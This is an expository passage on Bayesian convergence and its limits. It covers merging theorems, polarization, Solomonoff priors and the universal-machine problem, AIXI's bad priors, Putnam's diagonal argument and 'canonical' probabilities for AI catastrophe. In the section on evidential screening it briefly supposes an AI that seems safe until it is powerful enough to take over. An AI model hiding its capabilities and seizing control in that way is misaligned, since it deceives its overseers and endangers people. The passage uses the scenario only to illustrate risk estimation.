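If rationality required everyone's prior to be absolutely continuous with respect to a particular prior, we would need to know which one, and Nielsen and Stewart find no principled answer. Telling reasoners to give every possibility a positive probability doesn't help, because there are uncountably many endless sequences of heads and tails, and a prior can give positive probability to at most countably many of them. The philosopher John Earman considered the idea that shared judgments about what has zero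 probability help to define a scientific community. But defining the community this way would not explain how people who lack those shared judgments could come to share them.

Designers can choose priors that meet the condition. For example, Neth notes that Solomonoff priors, which favor data that short computer programs produce, are all absolutely continuous with respect to one another. Two superintelligences with such priors would be certain that their probabilities would merge, but only because their designers had chosen priors from the same family.

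### Lasting polarization with a finite list of possibilities

Reasoners can easily give every possibility on a finite list a positive probability, which guarantees absolute continuity. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2026) shows that their credences can still move apart permanently. In the main example, two agents want to know whether the best economic policy is liberal or conservative, and whether the best immigration policy is. A public signal reveals that the best policies are either both liberal or both conservative, without favoring either pair.

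| Best economic and immigration policies | Liberal-leaning agent, before → after | Conservative-leaning agent, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal, liberal | 3/8 → 3/4 | 1/8 → 1/4 |
| Liberal, conservative | 1/4 → 0 | 1/4 → 0 |
| Conservative, liberal | 1/4 → 0 | 1/4 → 0 |
| Conservative, conservative | 1/8 → 1/4 | 3/8 → 3/4 |

On each issue, the liberal-leaning agent's credence that the liberal policy is best rises from 62.5% to 75%, while the other agent's falls from 37.5% to 25%. However many more signals of the same kind they see, the agents will agree about future signals but not about policy, because the two remaining possibilities predict the same signals. This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, which requires evidence that would settle every statement.

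Danenberg also proves limits on this kind of polarization. In the example, the agents polarize on each issue separately, but not on the combination, since both become more confident that both conservative policies are best. If polarization must also cover such combinations, it can happen after one signal but cannot last through an endless series of signals. Under a still stronger definition that compares the agents' whole distributions, even one signal cannot cause it. Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff had already shown this last result for a single issue.

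Disagreement about how reliable the evidence is can have a similar effect. Danenberg cites a 2016 result by Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz that even slight uncertainty about the likelihoods of signals can leave agents with very different beliefs after endless data. Suen's *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* (2025) explains persistent disagreement by supposing that people are uncertain, and disagree, about the bias in public signals. Two machines reading the same newspapers could also keep disagreeing, because their priors include different models of how newspapers choose and distort stories.

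### Broad priors that miss the truth

*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) reviews what is known about whether a prior spread over all the hypotheses will find the truth. Statisticians call a prior consistent at a hypothesis if, whenever that hypothesis is true, the posterior concentrates around it with probability 1. For a die with six unknown chances, a prior is consistent at every hypothesis if it gives some probability to every region of possible chances, however small.

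This is not enough if the process can produce infinitely many different results, such as any whole number. David Freedman proved in 1963 that for any two hypotheses about the chances, there is a prior that gives positive probability to every region around the first, but if the first is true, the probability concentrates around the second as evidence accumulates. In 1965 he showed that, in a topological sense of "most", most priors fail for most hypotheses, even though these priors give positive probability to every region of the space. In 1986 Persi Diaconis and Freedman found further failures in a more ordinary problem, estimating the center of a set of measurements when the distribution of the errors is unknown.

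These failures are avoidable. Some priors for Freedman's problem are consistent at every hypothesis, and any prior is consistent at a hypothesis to which it gives positive probability. The formal results about Scientist AI guard against these failures by assuming that the true model has positive prior probability. But no prior can give positive probability to each of uncountably many hypotheses, so a designer who wants to cover all of them has to choose the prior carefully. Giving positive probability to every region of hypotheses is not enough to ensure consistency. Every prior also gives probability zero to the set of hypotheses at which it is inconsistent, so a reasoner will be confident that it will converge on the truth even when it won't.

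### Belot's objection

Belot bases an objection to Bayesianism on this confidence. Suppose a reasoner sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and wants to know whether it is periodic, meaning that one block of digits repeats forever. The reasoner succeeds if its credence that the sequence is periodic eventually stays on the correct side of 50%. Belot calls a prior open-minded if, whatever digits the reasoner has seen, some further digits would bring that credence to at least 50% and others would bring it below 50%.

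Any open-minded prior fails on some sequences. *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision* (Weatherson 2015) describes a prior that puts half its probability on a fair coin and half on periodic sequences, with more on those that repeat shorter blocks. After eight 0s, a reasoner with this prior is about 99% confident that the sequence is periodic. If the next digit is 1, that confidence falls to about 0.4%. If the same nine digits then appear twice more, it rises to 99.8%, and another unexpected digit would make it fall sharply again. An adversary choosing the digits could continue this forever, and the reasoner would never settle on an answer.

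Sequences on which the reasoner fails are typical in a topological sense. Suppose two players build a sequence by taking turns adding as many digits as they like. The first wants the reasoner to succeed, and the second wants it to fail. The second player can always win by adding digits on each turn that push the credence above 50% and then below it. Yet the reasoner gives probability zero to the set of sequences on which it fails. Belot objects that Bayesians must be certain they will succeed, even when they know how many sequences would make them fail. Belot doesn't blame them for the failure itself, since every other method faces the same difficulty.

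Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, replies that the argument does not work against Bayesians who reject countable additivity. This rule says that the probability that one of an endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true must equal the sum of their probabilities. Without it, a reasoner could give probability zero to each ticket in a lottery over all the whole numbers and still be certain that one will win. Elga shows that such a reasoner can doubt that its credences will converge to the truth. But rejecting the rule creates a problem for anyone who relies on merging. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, show that without countable additivity, two reasoners with compatible priors can still disagree persistently. Gong and colleagues also deny that credences which lead away from the truth should be called modest.

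Huttegger questions Belot's standards. No prior can be open-minded about every set of sequences, so a reasoner must choose where to be open-minded. A topologically large set can also be improbable, because topology concerns closeness and limits, while probability concerns rational belief. In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues add that Belot's topological conditions would themselves require extreme credences about long-run frequencies. Huttegger mainly replies that nobody ever observes an endless sequence. We use endless sequences to approximate long finite ones, and it isn't arrogant to expect to know the answer to a question about a thousand digits after seeing all of them.

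Weatherson accepts Belot's argument against reasoners with a single probability function, but not against those with imprecise credences. Weatherson constructs a set of probability functions that is open-minded about whether the sequence is periodic and gives a probability of at least 50% to its own failure. Weatherson admits that the set is not a reasonable state of belief for anyone, but it proves that open-mindedness and modesty are compatible.

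Huttegger's reply works well for predictions about a limited number of digits, but less well for whether the whole sequence is periodic, which no finite number of digits can settle. A reasoner with an open-minded prior is certain that its credence in periodicity will eventually stay above 50% if the sequence is periodic and below 50% if it isn't, but it will never know that it has reached that point. Scientific laws that cover infinitely many cases raise the same difficulty.

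### A reasoner with one finite history

A superintelligence would have only one finite history to learn from, so it would never reach the limit of endless data. But it could calculate how much the prior still mattered by repeating its calculations with other priors. For the coin, the two beta priors give probabilities for the next toss that differ by 40 percentage points after ten tosses and by 0.2 percentage points after ten thousand. This comparison is more informative than a theorem about endless data because it applies to the evidence the reasoner has.

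However, the result depends on which priors the reasoner compares. Suppose any prior from 1% to 10% is rational for the authorship of the manuscript, and everyone agrees that each independent match has a likelihood ratio of 18. Four matches would then raise every rational credence above 99.9%. If every prior above zero were rational, no finite number of matches would bring all the credences together, because some priors would be small enough to keep the credence low after that many matches. So finite evidence can remove the effect of the prior only if the most extreme priors are already ruled out as irrational, though more than one prior can still be rational.

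Suppes wrote in 1966, in a passage that Nielsen and Stewart quote, that a well-designed experiment will swamp the differences between priors. This is reasonable to expect for the boiling point of a compound, which any laboratory can measure again with instruments whose errors people understand. But scholars can't repeat the writing of a manuscript, and four independent tests of its style may not exist. Two machines could read everything that survives about it and still give the same claim about it probabilities of 15% and 67%, even though each was certain that endless evidence would have made them agree.

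## A universal prior built from computer programs

Two machines might avoid lasting disagreement if mathematics gave them a single prior broad enough for learning any pattern. In 1964 the American AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed such a prior, which favors data that short computer programs produce, and the mathematician Leonid Levin later made it rigorous. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, argue that a version of it gives the best possible inference for a reasoner with unlimited computing power. But Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, concludes that no universal method of prediction exists.

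### How the prior works

The reasoner first writes its data as a string of bits, such as 0000000000. It then imagines a universal machine, a computer able to run any program. The machine reads its program and prints its output one bit at a time, and it never erases what it has printed. Suppose a fair coin toss determines each bit of the program. The prior probability of a string x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x.

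Ten tosses produce any particular 10-bit program with probability 2^(−10), or about 1 in 1,000. Adding up the programs that work gives

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

If a program already prints x, the sum leaves out longer programs that only add bits to its end. The reasoner predicts by conditioning. If x1 is the string x followed by a 1, then

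M(next bit is 1 | x) = M(x1) / M(x)

Suppose the data so far are ten zeros, and only three programs matter. A 10-bit program prints 0 forever, and an 18-bit program prints ten 0s and then 1 forever. A 6-bit program tells the machine to copy the rest of its input, so it needs ten more bits to print ten zeros. The three contribute 2^(−10), 2^(−18) and 2^(−16), in the ratio 256 to 1 to 4. The first program continues with a 0, the second continues with a 1, and the third is equally likely to continue with either, because its next input bit is a coin toss. The probability of another 0 is therefore 258/261, or about 98.9%.

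A real universal machine has infinitely many programs, and some of them print ten zeros and then run forever without printing anything else. The probabilities of 0 and 1 as the next digit can therefore sum to less than 1. The reasoner can rescale them, or treat the missing part as the probability that the data end there.

### What the prior guarantees

Suppose a k-bit program prints the data that the reasoner is going to see. This program always contributes 2^(−k) to M of the data so far, so M never falls below that. M starts at 1 or less, and it falls by at least half each time the reasoner gives the actual next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most k times. If a 1,000-bit program prints the binary digits of π, the reasoner will make at most 1,000 such predictions, however many digits it sees.

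The guarantee also covers random processes, as long as a program can calculate their probabilities. Sterkenburg explains that the reasoner's predictions then converge to the true probabilities, except on a set of sequences that has probability zero under the process. For both results, the reasoner needs to know in advance only that the source is computable.

Sterkenburg thinks simplicity contributes little to this guarantee, although it may look like a proof that simplicity leads to truth. The guarantee holds because every computable hypothesis has some positive weight. Solomonoff's priors can also be written as weighted averages over a list of hypotheses, and almost any computable choice of positive weights gives one of these priors. Choosing a universal machine is therefore a way of choosing a prior over hypotheses.

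The reasoner also has to encode its questions as bits. Sunrises are easy to encode, with 1 for each day the sun rises. For the unsigned manuscript, it could encode the surviving documents and ask about a future observation, such as whether a signed draft will turn up in an archive. Neth notes that people can encode the same problem in many ways and that predictions depend on the encoding, but sets this aside because the choice of machine raises the same worry more directly.

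### The invariance theorem

There are infinitely many universal machines, and each defines its own prior. Defenders of the approach usually answer with the invariance theorem. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x on a machine U, written K_U(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x. Since U can run any program, it can run one that imitates another machine V. If that program has c bits, then for every string x

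K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) × M_V(x)

The number c, called the translation constant, depends on the two machines but not on the data, so its effect per bit shrinks as the data grow. For a string of a million bits, 100 extra bits of program change the complexity per bit by only 0.0001.

However, prior odds depend on the whole difference in program length. If changing machines adds 100 bits to the program for one hypothesis and none to its rival's, the prior odds change by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of ordinary text. In the manuscript example, where each match of style has a likelihood ratio of 18, offsetting that change would take 24 independent matches. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports a similar result for trained predictors that approximate a universal prior. The guarantee for these predictors keeps its form when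 the machine changes, but its constants grow exponentially with the translation constant.

Sterkenburg points out that the theorem is also weaker than it sounds, because the complexities per bit converge only if the two machines are fixed before the data grow. A reasoner already has one finite history, and someone can choose two machines whose complexities for those data differ by any amount. Ebtekar and colleagues accept a similar point, that for strings of any fixed length, one can get almost any probability distribution by choosing a suitable universal machine.

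Even with two fixed machines and endless data, invariance doesn't guarantee equal predictions. Sterkenburg reports that for every pair of Solomonoff predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge, though they may agree at many points. No program can print such a sequence, because both predictors would learn any sequence a program could print. Both predictors also give the set of all such sequences probability zero, so its existence is consistent with merging.

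### Grue and the gruesome machine

The all-zeros string shows how much the choice of machine can matter in the short run. Let 0 stand for a green emerald and 1 for a blue one, and suppose people observe ten emeralds before 2020. "All emeralds are green" predicts zeros forever. "All emeralds are grue" predicts ten zeros followed by ones, because a grue emerald that nobody observed before 2020 is blue.

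The first string is simpler in an ordinary programming language, but Neth describes a "gruesome" universal machine on which a string of zeros that changes to ones has the shorter program. Swapping the program lengths in the earlier example produces such a machine, on which printing 0 forever takes 18 bits and printing ten 0s followed by 1s takes 10. The table gives each machine's probability that the next bit is 0.

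| Zeros so far | Natural machine | Gruesome machine |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 83% |
| 10 | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| 11 | 99.6% | 67% |
| 20 | 99.999% | 99.8% |

The reasoner with the gruesome machine confidently predicts a blue emerald, sees a green one, and soon learns to predict green. But another gruesome machine could have a short program that prints twenty zeros, or a million, before switching to ones. For any amount of past evidence, there is a universal machine on which that evidence supports a change at the next observation.

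The gruesome machine looks artificial to us, but how artificial something looks can depend on the language we start with. Goodman made this point about words. Suppose "bleen" means blue if people observed it before 2020 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if people observed it before 2020, and bleen otherwise", which sounds just as artificial. The prior suggested for Scientist AI favors short descriptions, so it too requires a reason to prefer one language of description to another.

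### Bad priors for agents that act

A reasoner that only predicts will recover from a bad choice of machine if it sees enough data, but an agent that chooses its own actions may not. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, an idealized agent that uses a universal prior over environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Hutter invented AIXI, and he and Leike describe their results as entirely negative.

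In the main example, a "dogmatic" prior can make the agent follow any rule of behavior that a program can compute. The prior gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule and gives no reward ever again once the agent breaks it. An agent that obeys never sees evidence against this environment, because the environment's predictions match those of the ordinary universal prior until the agent breaks the rule.

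Suppose rewards average between 0 and 1. With one version of the prior, the agent is always about 99% confident that disobeying the rule would leave it with no reward, so it expects less than 0.01 from disobeying. It will follow the rule as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. If the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and the rule gets only every third bit right, the agent may do worse than random guessing.

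A small translation constant doesn't prevent this, since the machine behind this dogmatic prior needs only about 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine. For any agent with a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference" prior under which every course of action has the same expected reward.

These results matter for a superintelligence that decides which experiments to run. Two such machines with different priors might never collect the same evidence, so they could not rely on shared evidence to bring their probabilities into agreement. One remedy is Thompson sampling, in which an agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior and acts as if it were true. Leike (2016) proves in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that this method does as well as the best policy in the long run. But the agent has to take risks that may not be worthwhile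 according to its own prior.

### The search for a natural machine

Many of these problems would disappear if one universal machine were the right one. Picking the simplest machine doesn't work, because that requires a measure of simplicity, which the machine was supposed to provide (*Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity*, 2020). *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests looking for a natural way of encoding programs instead, since two universal machines with the same encoding behave identically. Encodings may be easier to argue about than machines, but the treatise acknowledges that this doesn't solve the problem.

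In 2010, Markus Müller tried to weight universal machines by how easily they can imitate one another. He considered a process that moves at random from one machine to another, with a higher probability of moving to a machine that the current one can imitate with a short program. If the process settled into a stable distribution, machines that are easy to imitate would get more weight, without anyone having to choose a preferred machine. But he showed that no stable distribution exists. Leike and Hutter consider a simpler rule, which accepts only machines that can imitate a reference machine, and be imitated by it, with short programs. They reject it because someone still has to choose the reference machine.

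Averaging over all the machines doesn't help either. Young (2026) proves in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that any weighted average of Solomonoff priors that includes every universal machine is itself a Solomonoff prior, and that every Solomonoff prior is such an average. So a reasoner that averages still has to choose the weights, and some choice produces the gruesome prior.

In *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, Özkural (2015) proposes using the universe itself as the machine. The complexity of a message is then the volume of the smallest physical device that could emit it, and the prior probability of a device with volume V is proportional to e^(−λV). This would penalize gruesome machines, because a device that stores arbitrary extra instructions takes up more space. It also ties the prior to physical volume, which doesn't depend on human language.

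But the formula contains a number λ that somebody has to choose. A device ten units of volume smaller than another is about 22,000 times as probable when λ is 1, but less than three times as probable when λ is 0.1. Özkural also offers six alternatives to volume, using energy or action (energy multiplied by time), without showing that one of them is correct. A reasoner would need to know the laws of physics to calculate any of these measures, although it was supposed to learn those laws from data. Solomonoff found a machine he considered objective but rejected it because it contained no prior information, which he thought a reasoner needed.

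Past success alone can't select the machine. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of an unknown rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. The reasoner has seen that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. The rule "leave the number unchanged" fits, but so do about 288 quintillion others, including a cubic formula that turns 0 into 9. They show that a record of past problems has the same limitation, because it is logically consistent with every possible next problem.

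Their own proposal makes simplicity relative to what the reasoner can already look up. They equip the universal machine with all of that information, such as a snapshot of the internet, and call it the reasoner's information vantage point. A program is then short if it is easy to specify using that information. For example, someone with access to a library can specify the text of *Hamlet* in a few words instead of writing out the whole play. They prove that another predictor can do much better only if its code contains information about the data that the reasoner's vantage point lacks.

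This makes the choice of machine less important, because the reasoner can look up an interpreter for another programming language instead of writing one from scratch. The translation constant may then be only the length of an address. But an address in an archive of 10^15 bits can take about 50 bits, so prior probabilities can still differ by a factor of about 10^15. The proposal is sensible advice for designers, but it also makes the prior depend on what the reasoner already has, so two machines with different libraries would start from different priors.

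### Putnam's diagonal argument

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, nobody could calculate its prior exactly. A program that has printed nothing for a billion steps might print ten zeros on the next one, and no general method can predict whether it will. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a deeper reason in a 1963 criticism of Carnap, when he showed that no computable method of prediction can learn every computable pattern.

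The proof is short. Let p be any program that takes a string of bits and calculates a probability for the next one. Build a sequence as follows:

1. Run p on the bits so far.
2. If p gives 1 a probability of at least 1/2, write 0. Otherwise, write 1.
3. Repeat forever.

Because p is a program, another program can carry out these steps, so the sequence is computable. But p never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, so it never learns the sequence, although another program can predict every bit with certainty.

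The sequence can be simple. If p always gives 1/2, like the reasoner who learns nothing from a hundred black ravens, the construction prints zeros forever. If p uses Carnap's formula with two colors and λ = 2, it prints 010101 and so on. Carnap's method never predicts this sequence better than a coin toss would, even though the pattern is obvious.

We can easily repair p for one such sequence by adding a hypothesis that predicts it, but the repaired program will fail on another sequence, and so will every later version. Building such a sequence for a sophisticated predictor usually requires running the predictor at every step, so a superintelligence would probably not encounter its own by accident. However, an adversary with a copy of the superintelligence could produce it deliberately.

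Exact Solomonoff predictors avoid the argument because no program can calculate their predictions. A program can approximate M(x) by running every program for longer and longer and adding 2^(−length) whenever another one prints x. The total never falls, and it converges to M(x). But a prediction is a ratio of two such values, so its estimate can rise or fall, and nobody can calculate how far it is from the exact value.

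### Neth's dilemma

Neth uses Putnam's argument to show that two standard defenses of Solomonoff's approach conflict. One is that the arbitrary choice of machine matters little because the resulting priors merge as data accumulate. The other is that real systems can approximate the prior even though nobody can compute it. But only the exact priors are guaranteed to merge, so the approximations may not merge.

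Suppose two laboratories build computable approximations of the universal prior, p and q. By Putnam's argument, p gives probability zero to some computable sequence D, but q can give D a positive probability. If it does, p and q differ on which events have probability zero, so the condition of Blackwell and Dubins's theorem fails. By Nielsen and Stewart's result, q then gives positive probability to lasting polarization.

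This can happen because the laboratories started from different universal machines. Agreeing on a natural machine would not be enough, because they could still stop their searches for short programs in different ways. If they agreed to use only approximations that merge with one another, all of their approximations would give probability zero to the same computable sequences. That would be a substantive assumption about the world, which the universal prior was supposed to avoid.

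A defender can reply that the approximations are only tools for estimating the reasoner's real prior, which is the exact one, just as a pocket calculator estimates π. Neth accepts that this reply would escape the dilemma but doubts that a physical system can have a prior that no program can compute, since such a system can represent and act on only computable priors. The comparison with π also fails because mathematicians can work out how many digits of an estimate of π are correct, whereas no program can give error bounds for Solomonoff's prior that always shrink to zero. Such a program would make the prior computable.

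Sterkenburg adds that advice to approximate "the" universal prior gives almost no guidance. For any computable method of prediction, even one that gives the next raven a probability of 1/2 forever, there is a universal machine and a limit on computation that make the method count as an approximation. Ebtekar and colleagues regard the exact prior as an ideal that helps explain why large neural networks learn so well, and they cite experiments that trained networks on the output of random programs. The ideal may help explain that learning, but it doesn't determine what probabilities two different networks should give to statements about the manuscript.

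### Conclusions that hold on every machine

A more modest defense keeps only the conclusions that do not depend on the choice of universal machine. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, debate a theory in which universal priors give the chances of an observer's next experience. The theory includes only claims that hold for every universal machine, provided the machine stays fixed as the data grow.

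Some claims pass this test. For example, after enough ones in a row, every Solomonoff predictor gives another one a probability close to 1. McQueen and Müller stress how similar the priors are compared with ordinary statistical hypotheses. A coin with a 51% chance of heads is about 10^86 times as likely as a fair coin to land heads 10,000 times in a row, and this ratio grows without limit as the run continues. The corresponding ratio for two universal machines stays within a fixed limit, however long the string.

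The limit also applies to predictions. Suppose the penalty for a prediction is the number of times one must halve 1 to reach the probability it gave to the bit that occurred, so a probability of 1/2 has a penalty of 1 and a probability of 1/4 has a penalty of 2. If two machines can each imitate the other with a 100-bit program, their total penalties on the same data never differ by more than 100. Over a million predictions, the difference averages at most 0.0001 per prediction. The two machines will therefore do almost equally well at tasks that involve huge numbers of predictions, such as forecasting tides or translating text.

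A difference of 100 could also come from a single outcome that one machine assigned a probability near one and the other a probability near zero. So the defense works for averages over long records, but it doesn't settle the probability for one question about one manuscript. The theory that McQueen and Müller debate has the same limitation, and they acknowledge that it doesn't quite supply concrete probabilities.

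### If the world is not computable

All the guarantees about learning the true source assume that a program can calculate the true source's probabilities. Özkural argues that physics supports this assumption. A finite quantum system has a finite description, a quantum computer can simulate any local quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps very slowly. The Bekenstein bound also limits how much information a region of finite size and energy can hold. Özkural even calls the prior's universal applicability physically proven.

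That is too strong, because the argument relies on current theories being complete in the relevant respects. Sterkenburg finds it hard to evaluate the claim that nature is computable. Minor violations of computability would do little harm, though. If a coin's chance of heads were a number that no program could calculate, a program could still specify its first fifty digits, and no realistic number of tosses would reveal the difference.

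A larger violation would be a physical device that correctly predicted, for any program, whether it would ever stop. No computable hypothesis could predict all of the device's answers. But a reasoner with a universal prior could still learn to trust the device and use it, because whenever a program did stop, the device would have predicted that it would.

On every sequence of data, computable or not, the total penalty of an exact Solomonoff predictor exceeds that of any given computable predictor by at most a constant. This guarantee requires no assumption about nature, only that the predictors it is compared with are programs. But Sterkenburg points out that the exact predictor isn't a program, so no one could use it. A superintelligence running on real hardware is a program, and by Putnam's argument there is a sequence on which some other program would outperform it by an amount that grows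 without limit.

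## Claims that the evidence hardly tests

If two hypotheses give the same probability to everything a reasoner observes, no amount of evidence can remove the effect of the prior. The likelihood ratio is always 1, so the odds rule leaves the prior odds unchanged. A ratio slightly above 1 can still matter if there are enough data. A thousand independent observations, each with a ratio of 1.001, multiply the odds by about 2.7, and ten thousand multiply them by about 22,000.

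### Four kinds of hard-to-test claim

Some theories predict the same observations. In Bohmian mechanics, an interpretation of quantum theory, particles always have definite positions and a wave guides them. In the many-worlds interpretation, there is only the wave, and every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe. In their standard forms, both give the same probabilities for the results of experiments, so no measurement favors either. A reasoner may prefer the one it finds simpler, but that preference comes from its prior. Some theories in which the wave spontaneously collapses predict slightly different results, and physicists have looked for the difference.

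All evidence of a past fact can disappear, but two machines would then disagree about it only if their priors differed. Nobody can now find out whether the number of people in the Roman Forum at noon on the day Caesar died was odd or even, but almost any sensible prior gives 50%, so the machines would agree. They might disagree about whether the unsigned manuscript's author later regretted writing it, if no surviving document bears on the question and their priors include different views of human nature.

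A reasoner has no earlier cases to count when judging unprecedented future events, such as AI killing everyone. What has happened so far may fit both a safe future and a disastrous one.

Other statements are hard to test because their truth conditions are unclear. A reasoner could count every hair on a man's head and still not know whether he is bald. Williamson holds that words like "bald" have sharp boundaries that nobody can know, so a credence of 50% could express uncertainty about where the boundary is. Other philosophers think that borderline statements are neither true nor false, or are true to some degree. On those views, there is no hidden fact to be uncertain about. Vagueness also affects forecasts. Suppose a reasoner gives a 10% probability to a pandemic that kills over a million people, and 3% to one that kills over ten million. Its probability for "a severe pandemic" could be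 either number, depending on what "severe" means.

### Canonical probabilities and screening

A 2026 post, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, applies the odds rule to events such as human extinction. It calls a probability canonical if it stays about the same across all reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence. The probability that a particular large asteroid will hit Earth is canonical, although nobody has seen such an impact.

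Suppose early observations show that an asteroid will cross a line a million kilometers long, with every point equally probable. Earth is about 12,700 kilometers wide, so if it lies on the line, the probability of an impact is about 1.3%. Further tracking shortens the line to 100,000 kilometers with Earth still on it, and the probability rises to about 13%. Then the line shrinks again and no longer includes Earth, so the probability falls almost to zero. The probability changes a great deal, but at each stage everyone who accepts the law of gravity and trusts the telescopes would agree on it.

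The author contrasts this with a dispute about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at almost any intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building AGI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die without it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, replied with a parable that compares AGI to an incoming asteroid. The author uses these positions only as illustrations, and notes that Bostrom considers risks from 1% to 99% without choosing one.

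The post compares a framework to a universal machine, because it determines which explanations are short and so have a high prior probability. One framework might give a short description of AI that seems safe until it is powerful enough to take over, while another might do the same for institutions that keep AI under control. If both kinds of model give the same probability to everything that has happened so far, another year without a catastrophe favors neither. The author calls this evidential screening. In the formal version, no evidence a reasoner could obtain changes the odds between the models by more than a few bits, where each bit is a factor of 2.

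The author connects screening to the economist Charles Manski's idea of partial identification. Suppose 80% of people answer a survey and half of them say yes. The true share is 40% if none of the others would have said yes, and 60% if all of them would have. Surveying more people with the same response rate does not narrow this range. Someone who assumes that those who didn't answer resemble those who did will report 50%, but the assumption, rather than the data, picks that number from the range. The author thinks that a single percentage for an unprecedented catastrophe likewise reflects the reasoner's framework more than the world.

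### How far apart screening can leave two reasoners

The post's main theorem quantifies this. Suppose a high-risk group of models gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.9 and a low-risk group gives it 0.05. One framework favors the high-risk group by 10 bits, or 1,024 to 1, and the other favors the low-risk group by the same amount. The evidence can shift these odds by at most 2 bits, a factor of 4.

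In the framework that favors high risk, the odds for that group are still at least 256 to 1 after the evidence. The total probability of a catastrophe is therefore at least

(256/257) × 0.9 + (1/257) × 0.05 ≈ 0.90

In the other framework it is at most

(1/257) × 0.9 + (256/257) × 0.05 ≈ 0.05

More generally, if the frameworks favor opposite groups by Δ bits and the evidence supplies at most B bits, the two totals differ by at least

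(p_high − p_low) × (1 − 2 / (1 + 2^(Δ − B)))

apart from a small correction for models outside the two groups.

A Bayesian averages over all the models, so moderate models might bring the totals closer together. If moderate models that give a probability of 0.4 had half the weight in both frameworks, the totals would be about 0.65 and 0.23. The author replies that a change of framework can shift the weight of whole families of models, including the moderate ones. That may happen, but the theorem assumes it, since the correction is small only if the two groups hold almost all the weight. The translation constant limits how large Δ can be, and the author does not estimate Δ for any real pair of frameworks.

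The amount of evidence matters just as much. The next table keeps the same two frameworks and adds evidence that favors the low-risk group.

| Evidence for low risk | Likelihood ratio | Total if the framework favors high risk | Total if it favors low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.899 | 0.051 |
| 2 bits | 4 | 0.897 | 0.050 |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 0.475 | 0.050 |
| 20 bits | About 1 million | 0.051 | 0.050 |

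Twenty independent observations, each twice as probable if the risk is low, would be enough to make the frameworks agree.

### Whether the evidence is really neutral

Screening is a condition of the theorem, so anyone applying the theorem has to show that screening holds in that case. The author sometimes treats screening as proven for all unprecedented risks, and claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors unchanged. That claim is true only for models that put almost all the danger more than a thousand years away. A model with a 1% risk of catastrophe every year gives a thousand safe years a probability of about 1 in 23,000. Those years would provide more than 14 bits of evidence against it relative to a model that predicts safety.

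Several writers have argued that estimates of risk from the historical record are biased, because nobody would be alive to observe an extinction. Thomas (2024) rejects the claim of bias in *Dispelling the anthropic shadow*.

A reader commenting on the post made the broader objection that the information people already have is more than enough to override the prior. The reader imagined intelligent aliens on a planet that no meteor has ever hit, who see one the size of the Moon heading straight for them. They can use physics and geology to work out what will happen. The reader argued that there is also plenty of indirect evidence about AI, because people who disagree about the danger rely on models of algorithms, economics and politics, and each model has consequences that other facts can test. An ideal reasoner with unlimited patience could follow all of these arguments to the end. It could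 even simulate a million civilizations building superintelligence, atom by atom, and see how many survived.

The author answered that the aliens understand how meteors cause damage, whereas people disagree about how AI would cause or avoid a catastrophe. Large amounts of data help only if the rival models give them different probabilities. Each side can adopt the other's successful account of economics or algorithms and keep its own view of the catastrophe. Unlimited computation also cannot replace missing evidence, because an ideal reasoner has only a weighted mixture of the programs that fit its data, not knowledge of the true laws of the universe.

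For an ideal reasoner, the reader's argument is the stronger one. An ideal reasoner sees everything that follows from a model, so two models that share all their physics, computer science and economics cannot easily lead it to different predictions. For their predictions to keep differing, one model would need an exception that starts later, like the switch from green to blue in "grue". A reasoner with an ordinary prior would give such exceptions little weight. It could still be uncertain about details it had not observed, such as what the people involved intend to do, but it would have far more evidence about these than a count of safe years.

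A real superintelligence could not simulate whole civilizations atom by atom, so it would need simplified models, and it might not know which simplifications leave out something important. The author's argument is stronger for such a machine, but only if its rival models fit the available evidence about equally well.

### What counts as permanent loss

The author also replied that a perfect simulation would not settle whether the final arrangement of atoms counted as doom. A common definition of an existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of humanity's potential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Greaves surveys alternatives, including definitions based on what eventually happens and on people's prospects at the time. Suppose a war leaves only a few farming villages, which have a 5% chance of ever recovering, and their descendants do recover. The war could be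 a catastrophe under a definition based on prospects, but not under one based on the outcome.

The post contains a more technical argument about the word "permanent". To estimate the probability of permanent loss from simulations, a reasoner needs a program that labels each simulated future as a permanent loss or not after reading a finite part of it. Suppose the program reads 10,000 years of ruin. Some futures that start this way later recover and others never do, but the program gives them all the same label. Every such program therefore misclassifies some futures.

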